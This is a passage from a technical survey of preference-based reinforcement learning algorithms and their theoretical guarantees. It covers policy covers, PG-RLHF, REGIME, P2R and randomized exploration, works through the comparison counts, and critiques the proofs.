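The main version of PEPS mixes steering and comparing, and keeps no record of how to reach each state. A variant, PEPS2, separates steering and comparing into two phases. In the first phase, it runs EULER for every state and stores a policy that reaches that state, and these policies together form a policy cover. PEPS2 then runs each policy repeatedly to estimate how often it reaches its state. In the second phase, PEPS2 uses these estimates to set an accuracy target for each state, returns to the states with the stored policies and holds the duels.

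Every duel now has a target, so any duelling-bandit algorithm with an accuracy guarantee works, including OPT-Maximize. Xu and colleagues state nearly the same bounds as for the second version of PEPS, with slightly better logarithmic factors. But their corollary omits the steps needed to estimate the reach probabilities, which number HS³/ε² in their theorem. In the example this is 4 million steps, as many as the leading term gives, and it exceeds the leading term whenever S is greater than HA.

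Storing a policy for each state is practical only when there are few states. Later methods build covers for environments where the learner must generalise from features.

### Tests in a grid and in random environments

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in two small environments. In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent moves right or down from one corner to the opposite corner, and three randomly chosen squares carry a reward of 1/3. The other environment has 20 states, 5 steps, and random transitions and rewards. A Bradley–Terry model generated the preferences between trajectories, with either almost no errors or considerable noise.

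The baselines were dueling posterior sampling (DPS) and Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), which explores by sometimes taking random actions. Over 32 repetitions, PEPS found better policies than both. With the nearly error-free judge, it almost always found the optimal policy in the grid. In the random environments, it led by more than two standard deviations. But with a different, very noisy judge, it did no better than the baselines in the grid.

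These results show that the idea works with few episodes, but they do not test the theorem. Each run had between two and eight episodes per non-terminal state, for a total of at most 120 in the grid, while the bounds are in the hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The tested version also replaced EULER with Q-learning and held duels at whatever state the agent reached. Xu and colleagues tuned the settings of PEPS but ran the baselines with default settings, which may explain part of PEPS's lead.

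### Estimating the reward instead

A learner can also avoid cycles by estimating the rewards and calculating each policy's value from them. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this with an algorithm called DPS, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible transitions and rewards. In each round, DPS draws two models from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and updates the distribution based on which policy the judge preferred. If the learner knows little about an action, the sampled rewards for it vary widely, so some draws make it look worth trying.

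DPS describes a trajectory by how often it visits each state-action pair, so there are SA unknown weights. The proof assumes that a trajectory's probability of winning a comparison is linear in the reward gap. Novoseller and colleagues prove a regret bound of S·√(2AT log A) over T steps, but only asymptotically, because the transition model has to converge first. Xu and colleagues object that this convergence could take time exponential in H. In Novoseller and colleagues' own tests, DPS clearly beat EPMC and came close to a method that observes the rewards. One test was RiverSwim, a six-state environment in which an easily found small reward distracts the agent from a larger one. DPS mostly did better there with a somewhat noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one, because the nearly perfect judge made it harder to escape the small reward.

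Dueling RL, the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, has a finite-time regret bound. Like Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, which chooses pairs of items, it compares the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain. When the transitions are known, the average features of each policy can be calculated exactly, and the regret is of order d√T for d features, regardless of the number of states. The abstract gives this bound as S·H·d·√T, where S appears to be the limit on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of states.

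If the transitions are unknown, Dueling RL has two kinds of uncertainty to reduce. For the reward, it uses a feature covariance matrix V, built from the estimated average features φ̂(π) of the policies it has compared. For the transitions, it counts the visits N(s, a) to each state-action pair and assigns the pair a bonus proportional to 1/√N(s, a), up to a cap. Let B̂(π) be the average sum of these bonuses along a trajectory of π in the estimated environment. The learner then picks the two candidates with the largest

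ξ‖φ̂(π₁) − φ̂(π₂)‖_{V⁻¹} + 2B̂(π₁) + 2B̂(π₂),

where ξ is the radius of the confidence set for the reward weights, enlarged to allow for errors in the estimated transitions. It may therefore choose a pair because the comparison would be informative about the reward, or because the policies lead to rarely tried actions.

Over T rounds, with two trajectories and one comparison in each, the regret is of order

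κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S·√(AdT),

where κ is the inverse of the curvature constant. This is the bound in the theorem. The abstract states a smaller one, which the proof does not support. One step of the proof also counts only the A^S policies that choose actions from the current state alone, although the paper allows policies that depend on the whole history. The bound is therefore on firmer ground when the reward is a sum over steps.

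For the environment in the cost table, with one feature per state-action pair and κ = 5, the three terms are 400√T, 2,000√T and 4,000√T. The last two, which come from unknown transitions, make up 94% of the total. The average loss falls to 0.1 after about 4 billion rounds. Dueling RL requests a judgement in every round, even when the round is mainly useful for learning the transitions, while the bound for PEPS is 200,000 comparisons. The advantages of Dueling RL are that it limits the losses during learning and allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory.

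It is also hard to run, because the learner has to check each policy against every other to find the candidates. Even this small environment has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, policies that depend only on the current state. DPS avoids this search by solving an ordinary planning problem for each sampled model. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) has since proved both a regret bound and a guarantee for the final policy with randomised exploration. Its method stays tractable as long as the learner can solve ordinary reinforcement-learning problems.

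## Policy covers: growing the set of places the learner can reach

PEPS2 stores a separate policy for each state. If states share features, a policy cover can be much smaller, because a few policies may collect data on every combination of features that matters. *PC-PG* (Policy Cover–Policy Gradient) builds such a cover when the learner can observe rewards. Du and colleagues replaced the rewards with comparisons in their version, PG-RLHF.

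In both papers, an attempt ends after each step with a small probability. In this section, H is the average length of an attempt, so that probability is 1/H. (The papers write this probability as 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, but below, γ remains the curvature constant.) The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, so no policy has a value above H.

### Starting from where old policies have been

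A policy gradient method runs its current policy, estimates which actions led to more reward than average, and makes those actions slightly more likely. It learns only about states that the current policy visits. In the 20-step combination lock with five actions, a random policy almost never finds the reward, so the method has nothing to reinforce. If the agent could start each attempt at the deepest point it had reached, a random action would take it one step further one time in five.

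PC-PG uses its old policies to get to such starting points. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the newest policy many times and average φφᵀ over the state-action pairs it visits, where φ is the feature vector of a pair. Add the result to a cover matrix Σ_cov, which starts as λI.
2. Give a bonus of H to every pair for which φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ is at least a threshold β, and no bonus to the others.
3. Train a new policy on the sum of reward and bonus. In each training attempt, a randomly chosen old policy acts first, and the new policy takes over after a random number of steps.
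4. Add the new policy to the cover.

The new policy trains from the average of all the places that earlier policies visited. It can still return to those places because the old policies stay in the cover.

The quantity in step 2 is the square of the width in the elliptical bonus. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this quantity equals 1/(λ + v), where v is the share of time each policy spends on that pair, summed over all policies in the cover. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a pair loses its bonus once v exceeds 1. When H = 10, a policy that visits the pair at only one step spends at most a tenth of its time there, so removing the bonus takes more than ten such policies.

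This bonus stays at H until the pair is well covered and then drops to zero, whereas the elliptical bonus shrinks gradually. Since H is also the most that any policy can earn in one attempt, a single visit to a poorly covered pair is worth at least as much as a whole attempt spent on well-covered pairs. *Curious Explorer* (Miani, Parton and Romito, 2021) traces this kind of bonus to R-MAX, a 2002 algorithm that treats rarely visited states as if they gave the highest possible reward. Its own method also sets all other rewards to zero during exploration.

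For the training in step 3, PC-PG fits a critic, which predicts how much reward and bonus will follow an action. The critic is a linear function wᵀφ(s, a). It leaves out the bonus for the pair (s, a) itself, because the learner can calculate that exactly and a linear function could not represent its sudden drop. The policy then changes according to

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η · wᵀφ(s, a)),

where η is the step size. PC-PG repeats the fit and the update T times. In states where some action still carries a bonus, it skips the update and chooses at random among those actions.

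This procedure must eventually produce a good policy. If a new policy spends much of its time on poorly covered pairs, the cover grows. Otherwise the bonus adds little to its value, so a policy that is nearly optimal for reward plus bonus is also nearly optimal for reward alone. The elliptical potential lemma limits how long the cover can keep growing. With d features and λ = 1, the shares of time that N successive policies spend on poorly covered pairs add up to at most about (2d/β)·log(1 + N/d). The average share therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/N.

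### Why it helps to keep the old policies

*PC-PG* tests the method on a pair of combination locks with ten actions per step. Nine of the ten lead to a dead end, and each correct action carries a small penalty. One lock holds a reward of 5 and the other a reward of 2, and the agent cannot tell which lock holds the larger reward without opening both. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the agent found the larger reward.

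| Method | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO alone, a widely used policy gradient method, learns to avoid the penalties by heading for a dead end. With the novelty bonus, random network distillation, the agent reaches the end of one lock. By then its policy is nearly deterministic and no longer tries the other, so it finds the larger reward about half the time. PC-PG still has policies from before it committed to either lock, and it can start new attempts from the states they reach. The tested version used neural networks and a gradual bonus, φᵀΣ_cov⁻¹φ, instead of the on-off bonus in the theorem.

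### Adding the judge

PG-RLHF keeps this structure and adds two steps for learning the reward. Each of its N phases runs as follows:

1. Run the newest policy K times and update the cover matrix.
2. Collect M comparisons. For each one, pick a past policy at random and let it act from a starting point drawn from the cover it was trained on. The judge compares this explored trajectory with a baseline trajectory, which a fixed baseline policy produces from the initial state.
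3. Fit the reward weights θ̂ by logistic regression on the differences in summed features, using only the M comparisons from this phase.
4. Train a new policy with PC-PG's inner loop, using the estimated reward θ̂ᵀφ plus the bonus. This takes T updates, each based on M_Q samples for the critic, and no comparisons.
5. Add the average of the T resulting policies to the cover.

At the end, the learner picks one of the N trained policies at random and follows it. The learner's value is therefore the average value of all N policies, including the early ones that mostly explored.

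The learner trains on trajectories that start from the cover, so reward errors do the most damage there, and step 2 takes its comparisons from that region. Step 3 discards all earlier answers, which is wasteful. But the learner chooses each phase's trajectories without seeing that phase's answers, so Du and colleagues can use Zhu and colleagues' error bound for fixed pairs.

A human judge might find these comparisons strange because the explored trajectory usually begins mid-task, while the baseline trajectory begins at the start. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the judge adds up the rewards in each trajectory and ignores the difference in starting points.

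### Five sources of error

Theorem 4.2 of Du and colleagues bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one. The bound is a sum of five terms. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. A is the number of actions, and ε_bias and c come from assumptions explained below.

| Error | Size | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer: the critic is wrong where the best policy goes | H√(A·ε_bias) | Better features |
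| Optimisation: the policy has not finished improving | H³/√T | More updates per phase |
| Critic: too few samples to predict future reward | H³√(βN) / M_Q^(1/4) | More critic samples |
| Reward: too few comparisons | H²√(βNd) / (γ^(1/2)·c^(1/4)·M^(1/4)) | More comparisons |
| Exploration: time spent on poorly covered pairs | dH/(βN) | More phases |

The fourth roots arise because the proof takes a square root twice. The error in the reward weights shrinks as 1/√M, and so does the resulting error in predicted future reward. The proof uses this to bound the squared error of the critic, so the critic's error shrinks only as M^(−1/4), and halving the reward term takes 16 times as many comparisons.

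Raising βN reduces the exploration error but increases the errors in the critic and the reward. With a larger N, the cover averages over more policies, and each one makes up a smaller part of it. A place that only one policy reaches then counts for little when the learner fits the critic, so the critic's predictions there can be poor.

### Measuring uncertainty over whole trajectories

The main new step in the proof is to express the reward error in terms of whole trajectories. Du and colleagues bound the error in predicted future reward by

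E[‖φ(τ)‖_{Σ⁻¹}] · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ,

where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along a trajectory τ of the policy in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the compared differences. The right-hand factor is the error that Zhu and colleagues bound. The left-hand factor is the width of the trajectory as a whole.

Summing the widths of the separate steps would not work. In the key-and-door example, the width for doing both fell to 0.10, while the separate widths still added up to 1.42. Evaluating a policy that always does both requires only the total for the two steps. If a new policy picks up the key but leaves the door shut, its trajectories have a large width, and comparing them in the next phase reduces it. The potential lemma limits how often such large widths can occur, because the vectors in both the sum and the matrix are features of whole trajectories.

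One mismatch remains. The matrix contains differences φ(τ) − φ(τ_b), where τ_b is a baseline trajectory, but the error bound needs the width of φ(τ) alone. The proof therefore writes

φ(τ) = [φ(τ) − φ(τ_b)] + φ(τ_b).

The lemma handles the difference in brackets. For the remaining part, the comparisons must also contain information about the features of the baseline trajectories themselves, and Du and colleagues assume that they do. For some constant c between 0 and 1, and for every direction u, they require

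E[(uᵀφ(τ) − uᵀφ(τ_b))²] ≥ c · E[(uᵀφ(τ_b))²].

With this, the baseline part adds up to about (d/c)·log N over all the phases.

The assumption must hold for explored trajectories that start from any state-action pair and follow any policy. This is too strong for an ordinary task with a separate feature for each pair. Let u count the visits to the initial state, and suppose that the agent never returns there. If the explored trajectory also starts in the initial state, the count is 1 in both trajectories. The left side is then zero and the right side is c, so the assumption fails for every positive c.

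Comparisons cannot be used to identify a reward that every trajectory collects exactly once, just as they cannot be used to identify the absolute level of reward, and the learner does not need to know either. But the proof bounds the error in absolute values, so it needs an assumption that rules out such cases. The algorithm may work under a weaker assumption than the one stated. When H = 10, about nine in ten of its explored trajectories start somewhere other than the initial state, and in those comparisons the trajectories do differ in how many times they collect the reward. A baseline whose features are all zero would also satisfy the assumption, but no such baseline exists when each pair has its own feature.

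### What more data cannot correct

The transfer error ε_bias is the only one of the five that stays the same however long the learner runs. Suppose the learner knew the true reward and used unlimited samples to fit the best linear critic on the states in its cover. Then ε_bias is the largest mean squared error this critic can have, in any phase, on the states the best policy visits, with actions chosen at random. It is zero if every state-action pair has its own feature, or in a linear Markov decision process, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features.

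Elsewhere, small errors can add a lot to the bound. With five actions and H = 10, a mean squared error of 0.01 means that the critic is typically wrong by 0.1, on a scale where the true reward alone can add up to 10. The term 2H√(A·ε_bias) in the full bound is then about 4.5. To keep it below 1, the typical error must be about 0.02 or less.

Requiring accuracy on average over the states a good policy visits is weaker than requiring it everywhere. *PC-PG* illustrates this with a task in which going left at the start earns a safe reward of 0.5, while going right leads into a huge tree of states with meaningless features. As long as the features in the tree do not overlap with those on the left, PC-PG provably finds a policy worth at least 0.5 − ε, though it may miss a better one in the tree. A method such as Q-learning passes value estimates back from state to state, so it could overestimate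 the tree and go right, although the paper does not prove that it would.

The same trade-off appears when the learner merges similar states to save memory. Earlier methods can lose H² times the largest difference between any two merged states, while PC-PG can lose 2H³ times the average difference along the best policy's path. With H = 10, PC-PG's guarantee is better only if the average is less than a twentieth of the maximum.

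### How fast the number of comparisons grows

To find how many comparisons an ε-optimal policy requires, one can set each of the other four terms to about ε. For the exploration term, this gives βN ≈ dH/ε. Putting this into the reward term and solving for M gives

M ≈ H¹⁰d⁴ / (γ²·c·ε⁶)

comparisons per phase, which agrees with the settings in the paper's appendix.

The number of phases depends on how small β has to be. The bound in the theorem does not require β to be small, but the full bound in the appendix has two more terms, both due to the multiples of the identity matrix that the learner adds to its matrices. Extra samples do not reduce these terms, so β has to shrink as ε⁵, and the number of phases then grows as 1/ε⁶.

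The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε¹² comparisons, so halving ε multiplies their number by 4,096. The total number of environment steps grows faster, as 1/ε¹⁸, mostly because the proof requires about N² attempts per phase to estimate the cover matrix. For PEPS, which works only with few states, comparisons grow as 1/ε². The exponents 12 and 18 probably reflect the proof more than the algorithm, since repeated square roots and fresh samples in every phase both raise them.

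The curvature constant γ is a worse problem. Du and colleagues define it as

γ = 1/(2 + e^(−2LW) + e^(2LW)),

where L is the largest trajectory length and W the largest length allowed for the reward weights. They call the sample requirement polynomial in a list of quantities that includes 1/γ, but 1/γ is itself exponential in L. For trajectories of at most ten steps and W = 1, 1/γ² is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and M is proportional to it. The last line of their calculation drops γ altogether, which is justified only if the comparisons make up a small part of the total.

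L also has to grow with M. Attempts end at random, so L must be large enough that probably no sampled trajectory exceeds it. The proof sets L = H·log(1/δ′), where δ′ is the failure probability allowed for each sample. More comparisons mean more trajectories, so δ′ has to shrink at least as fast as 1/M. With W = 1, as in the proof, 1/γ² is then at least M^(4H). The formula for M contains this factor, so with H = 10 its right-hand side grows at least as fast as M⁴⁰, and no M can satisfy the appendix's settings taken literally.

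Ending every attempt after a fixed number of steps should repair this. A limit of H·log(H/ε) steps changes the value of a policy by at most ε. The requirement is then finite but still enormous, with 1/γ² about 10⁸⁰ for H = 10 and ε = 0.1. The problem largely disappears if the learner knows that no two trajectories differ in total reward by more than 1. It can then restrict its estimates to respect that bound, which makes γ at least 0.197 and 1/γ² at most 26.

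### The Bidirectional Lock

Du and colleagues tested PG-RLHF on a smaller version of the two locks, with 22 states and 5 actions. Always taking the good action opens the first lock, for a reward of 1, unless the learner slips into a bad state, which has a 5% chance of happening on each move along the lock. Any other first action may lead to the second lock, which gives a reward of 0.3. Each bad state gives a reward of 0.02, just enough to mislead a short-sighted learner. Each of the 110 state-action pairs has its own feature. Du and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 phases with K = M = M_Q = 2,500 and repeated each experiment 50 times.

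PG-RLHF learned the optimal policy and did about as well as PC-PG, which observed the true rewards. According to the paper's formula, the number of trajectories is N(K + 2M + 2T·M_Q), since each comparison and each critic sample requires two trajectories.

| Updates per phase (T) | Trajectories | Comparisons | Comparisons as a share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 million | 75,000 | 0.97% |
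| 100 | 15.2 million | 75,000 | 0.49% |
| 200 | 30.2 million | 75,000 | 0.25% |

In this environment, learning from comparisons instead of observed rewards added only 150,000 trajectories to what PC-PG used, or 2% at T = 50.

The experiment is weaker evidence about exploration. A random agent opens the better lock about once in 6,500 attempts, allowing for attempts that end early, so it would succeed more than a thousand times in 7.7 million attempts. Du and colleagues did not include a learner without a cover, so it is unclear whether the cover was necessary. The run was also too short for the theorem's bound to rule anything out. With 110 features and 30 phases, the bound on the time spent on poorly covered pairs is at least 53, even with the largest β that still awards a bonus, but that time cannot exceed 30.

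### Does this explain why feedback is cheap?

Du and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that human feedback on fewer than 1% of an agent's interactions can be enough for complex tasks. They explain this by the ratio of comparisons to critic samples, M/(T·M_Q), which is about 1/T when M and M_Q are about equal.

Part of this explanation is convincing. Once the learner has estimated the reward, it can update its policy many times without requesting new judgements, so it needs far fewer of them than an algorithm that requests new ones for every update.

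But a low ratio does not mean that the number of comparisons is small. Going from 50 to 200 updates cuts the share of comparisons to about a quarter of what it was, only because the agent does more. The judge still has to make all 75,000 comparisons, which at a minute each would take 1,250 hours for an environment with 22 states.

The assumption that M and M_Q are about equal is also doubtful. Both errors shrink as a fourth root, but their other factors differ. With the paper's settings, M/M_Q is d²/(4H⁴γ²c), leaving out constants. For the lock, this is about 8/c if γ = 0.197. If γ shrinks exponentially with trajectory length, the comparisons can easily outnumber the critic samples. The 1/T argument therefore applies when reward differences are modest and the baseline is informative. It would not explain why little feedback is needed in a long task where one trajectory can be vastly better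 than another.

### Neural networks

A second algorithm, NN-PG-RLHF, uses two-layer neural networks for the reward, the critic and the policy. The proof keeps the weights close to their random starting values, where a wide network is almost linear in its weights. The features are the network's responses to small changes in those weights, with md features for m neurons and d inputs. Most of the linear analysis still applies with these features. Du and colleagues also have to account for the bias in the logistic regression that arises when the network can only approximate the reward.

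The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It includes an approximation error that shrinks as m^(−1/16) for a network of m neurons, so halving the error takes 65,536 times as many neurons. A wider network also has more features to explore, and the exponent in its curvature constant grows as √m, so the same increase in width makes that exponent up to 256 times as large. The lock experiment used the linear version, so it does not test the neural version.

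### Covers without a reward

PG-RLHF requests comparisons in every phase, even early on, when the learner has seen little of the environment. But building a cover does not require a reward. *PC-PG* includes a test in mazes where the reward is always zero. Over 10 million steps, PC-PG visited a much larger share of the locations than PPO did, with or without the novelty bonus.

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, give a general measure of how good such a cover is. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π visits a pair at a given step, and d^p(s, a) the same probability for a policy drawn at random from the cover. The measure is the largest value, over all policies π, of

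E_π[ d^π(s, a) / (d^p(s, a) + ε·d^π(s, a)) ],

where E_π averages over the pairs that π visits and ε is a small constant. Low values are better. In the two-lock task, suppose the cover has one policy for each lock and chooses between them with equal probability. For a policy that opens either lock, the ratio inside the lock is then slightly below 2. If the cover has lost the policy for one of the locks, the ratio there rises to 1/ε, or 100 when ε = 0.01.

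Amortila and colleagues prove that data from a cover with a low value are enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function chosen later, given suitable function classes. The lowest value a cover can reach is never more than the environment's coverability. The measure compares visit probabilities, so a state that every policy rarely reaches does not make it large. Ordinary policy optimisation can find a good cover when the transitions are known, and the learner can also build one in an unknown environment without any preference judgements.

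## Exploring first and asking only when an answer is needed

If a learner can build a policy cover without a judge, it can wait to request judgements until it knows which ones would be most informative. Dueling RL requests one in every round, so the judge has to be available throughout training. However, developers usually collect human preferences in fixed batches, as Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues point out in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025). Several methods need fewer comparisons than Dueling RL, but only some still work if all the answers arrive at once.

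### Collecting every comparison at once

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called REGIME for exactly that case:

1. Explore without any reward and learn a model of the transitions.
2. In this model, find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions the data do not yet cover. Add their difference to the feature covariance matrix Σ, and repeat until there are N pairs.
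3. Run each pair once in the real environment.
4. Have the judge compare all N pairs of trajectories.
5. Estimate the reward weights by logistic regression and return the policy that is best under the estimated reward and transitions.

Step 2 works without answers because the reward is linear in known features. The value of a policy is then its average feature vector φ(π) multiplied by the weights, so the learner can look for the pair with the largest width, ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, before it knows any of the weights. In the example with the key and the door, suppose the agent can do nothing, take the key, or take the key and open the door. The widest pair at first is doing both against doing nothing. After that comparison, all three possible pairs are equally wide, and REGIME then selects them equally often. It never compares doing both against doing nothing a hundred times while the value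 of the key remains unknown.

The proof is short. Since the returned policy π̂ has the highest estimated value, its loss satisfies, if the transitions are known,

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π̂)‖_{Σ⁻¹} · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ.

The second factor is the estimation error that Zhu and colleagues bound. Their bound for fixed pairs applies because REGIME chooses every pair before it collects any answers. The first factor is the width of the pair (π⋆, π̂). The learner could have chosen this pair in any round but always chose the widest one, so the width of (π⋆, π̂) is at most the average width of the chosen pairs. With d features at each of H steps, the potential lemma limits that average to √(2Hd·log(1 + N/(Hd))/N). For 10 features, 5 steps and 250,000 comparisons, the limit is about 0.06.

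### What REGIME saves

The number of comparisons in the theorem is of order κ²d²/ε², where κ is again the inverse of the curvature constant. This leaves out logarithms, the limits on the lengths of features and weights, and a factor of H⁵. Neither the number of states nor the difficulty of the transitions appears in it. Those affect only the number of trajectory pairs, which is of order (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² for an environment with S states and A actions. Dueling RL needs about as many trajectory pairs, but it requests a comparison for each. The table gives the two terms for 4 actions, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1.

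| Environment | Learning the reward, κ²d²/ε² | Learning the transitions, S²Ad/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 states, 10 features | 250,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2,000 states, 10 features | 250,000 | 16 billion |
| 20 states, one feature per state-action pair (80) | 16 million | 12.8 million |

REGIME needs comparisons only for the first column. With 2,000 states and 10 features, this greatly reduces the number of comparisons. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the reduction is less than half. PEPS, which compares actions state by state, has a bound of 200,000 comparisons for an environment of that size. So REGIME is most useful when a few features describe the reward of a large environment.

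The first step of REGIME assumes an exploration method that can learn the transitions accurately on average under every policy. Zhan and colleagues replace this assumption with a concrete procedure for linear Markov decision processes. The learner runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm with the elliptical bonus, divided by H, as its reward, so the agent keeps moving on to unfamiliar places.

The learner then has to estimate φ(π) for policies it has never run. To do this, it treats each feature as an artificial reward. The average total of that reward under π is the corresponding entry of φ(π), so standard policy evaluation can estimate it from the exploration data.

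The number of trajectories this version needs grows as d⁵/ε² times the logarithm of the number of policies the learner has to tell apart. For the policy class the paper recommends, that logarithm is roughly proportional to d. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, this version needs about 100 million trajectories and still 250,000 comparisons, again leaving out H and the other factors.

REGIME collects its trajectories without using any reward, so a second judge with different preferences could label the same pairs, and the learner would not have to explore again. But because the learner asks all its questions at once, it can't use early answers to drop bad policies, and it has to learn the reward well enough to rank all of them.

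### Turning comparisons into rewards

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm needs rewards only for the trajectories it produces, and it produces fewer bad ones as it improves. Wang, Liu and Jin use both properties in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, where they place a preference-to-reward interface, P2R, between the unchanged algorithm and the judge.

P2R first runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ₀ for all later comparisons. It also keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, there are two possibilities:

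- If all the functions in the set nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀), P2R returns that value without troubling the judge.
- Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ m times. P2R converts the share of wins into a reward by inverting the logistic function, and drops the functions that no longer fit.

For example, a trajectory that wins 73% of its comparisons with τ₀ gets a reward of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. All rewards are relative to τ₀, but this doesn't change which policy is best.

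These rewards are approximate, so the algorithm has to tolerate errors. The paper calls an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy when the reward of every trajectory is off by up to g(ε). This is easy to satisfy when there are few states and P2R supplies a reward for each step. Errors of ε/(4H) per step change the value of any policy by at most ε/4, and the gap between two policies by at most ε/2. An algorithm that finds an ε/2-optimal policy for the approximate rewards has therefore found an ε-optimal policy for the true ones.

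P2R does not change the number of interactions the algorithm needs. The number of comparisons is on the order of κ²d_R²/g(ε)², where d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward class, which for linear rewards is roughly the number of features. One factor of d_R is the number of trajectories on which the reward functions can differ enough to trigger a request. The other comes from m, the number of times the comparison is repeated for each of these trajectories.

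The paper works this out for UCBVI-BF, a standard algorithm for environments with few states, with a judge who compares the immediate rewards of single state-action pairs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the result is H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. With 20 states (S), 4 actions (A), 5 steps (H), κ = 5, rewards of up to 1 per step, and ε = 0.5, a tenth of the highest possible value, this gives 40,000 episodes and 16 million comparisons. The judge sees at most about 80 different state-action pairs, each 200,000 times.

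That is a strange thing to ask of a person, who would probably give the same answer every time. The calculation needs independent answers, so in practice it needs many judges who share one hidden reward. (The paper has a similar doubt about its extension to rankings, where one evaluator would have to rank copies of the same two items independently.)

The claim that comparisons do not grow with the interaction cost also depends on the algorithm. The paper shows how to make any algorithm robust, but only to errors of about 1/C, where C is its interaction cost. With that error tolerance, the number of comparisons in the theorem grows as C².

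P2R must also know exactly how reward gaps translate into win rates. Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The logistic function fits these numbers, and so does another curve that the paper constructs. But the two curves disagree about whether a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is better than the middle outcome for certain. (The paper prints these two chances the wrong way round, in which case both curves favour the middle outcome.)

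P2R fails if the judge is available only once. It needs up to d_R batches, one for each trajectory that triggers a request, and it cannot prepare them in advance because the rewards P2R returns influence which trajectories the algorithm produces next.

### Random rewards instead of a bonus

The second step of REGIME, finding the widest pair of policies, is hard to compute. Ordinary planning works backwards from the last time step and adds up rewards, but the width of a pair is not a sum over time steps. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximising such a bonus is intractable even with few states. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent inside the learned model, but this may stop at a pair whose width is far below the maximum.

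Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, replace the bonus with noise. In each round, their learner draws reward weights from a normal distribution centred on the estimate θ̂, with covariance s²V⁻¹, where V is the feature covariance matrix of the comparisons and s sets the amount of noise. The draws vary most in the directions with the fewest comparisons. Each draw assigns a reward to every single step, so ordinary planning can find the best policy for it. (The learner also perturbs its estimates of future value, because the transitions are unknown too.)

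In the earlier example, the learner estimated a weight of 0.5 for detail after 399 comparisons and 0.3 for formality after 3. With s = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for detail and 0.5 for formality. The sampled weight for formality exceeds the one for detail in about 35% of draws, whereas the optimistic learner at first chose formality every time.

The learner runs its new policy and the one from the previous round, which gives it two trajectories to compare. It then draws many pairs of weight vectors and calculates the reward difference between the trajectories under each vector. It asks the judge for a comparison only if the average absolute gap between the two results in each pair exceeds a threshold q. For normal draws, this average is exactly 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, times the elliptical width of the trajectory pair. The rule therefore selects the trajectory pairs that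 would receive a large bonus, and the potential lemma limits how many there can be.

Over T rounds, with G² = κ + B² and B the largest length allowed for the weights, Wu and Sun prove

regret of order q·T·√d + G·d³·H^(5/2)·√T + G³·d^(17/2)·H^(11/2),

with a number of comparisons of order G⁴d⁴/q². (Applying the potential lemma directly to the rule seems to give G²d²/q², which is smaller.) A higher threshold saves comparisons and costs regret. If q = T^(−b) for some b up to 1/2, regret grows as T^(1−b) and comparisons as T^(2b). For a million rounds, ignoring every factor except T, the trade-off looks like this:

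| b | Average loss per round | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.03 | 1,000 |

Accepting ten times the regret cuts the number of comparisons to a hundredth. Sekhari and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this tradeoff in general, since any learner with regret of order T^(1−b) needs at least order T^(2b) comparisons on some problem.

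The other factors are much less favourable. With 10 features, 5 steps, κ = 5 and B = 1, the last term of the regret bound is about 3 × 10¹³. Two policies can lose at most 2 per round on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing in the first ten trillion rounds.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduce the regret to order √(κd³T), so it grows with d^(3/2) instead of d³. They also allow any environment where an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for a given reward. But their regret counts only the two policies compared in each round, not any attempts that algorithm makes while training.

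Wu and Sun's learner could not work with a single batch of answers. Its rule for requesting answers uses only features, but its policies depend on θ̂ and so on all the earlier answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues have a variant for pure exploration that centres its random draws of the reward on zero instead of θ̂. Each round then trains a policy for a random reward that points mostly in poorly covered directions. The choice of trajectories doesn't depend on the answers, so the judge could give all the answers at the end, and the variant is a workable substitute for REGIME's search over pairs. Another of their algorithms collects several batches, picks the most informative pairs in each, and has people answer them in parallel.

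### Starting from comparisons that already exist

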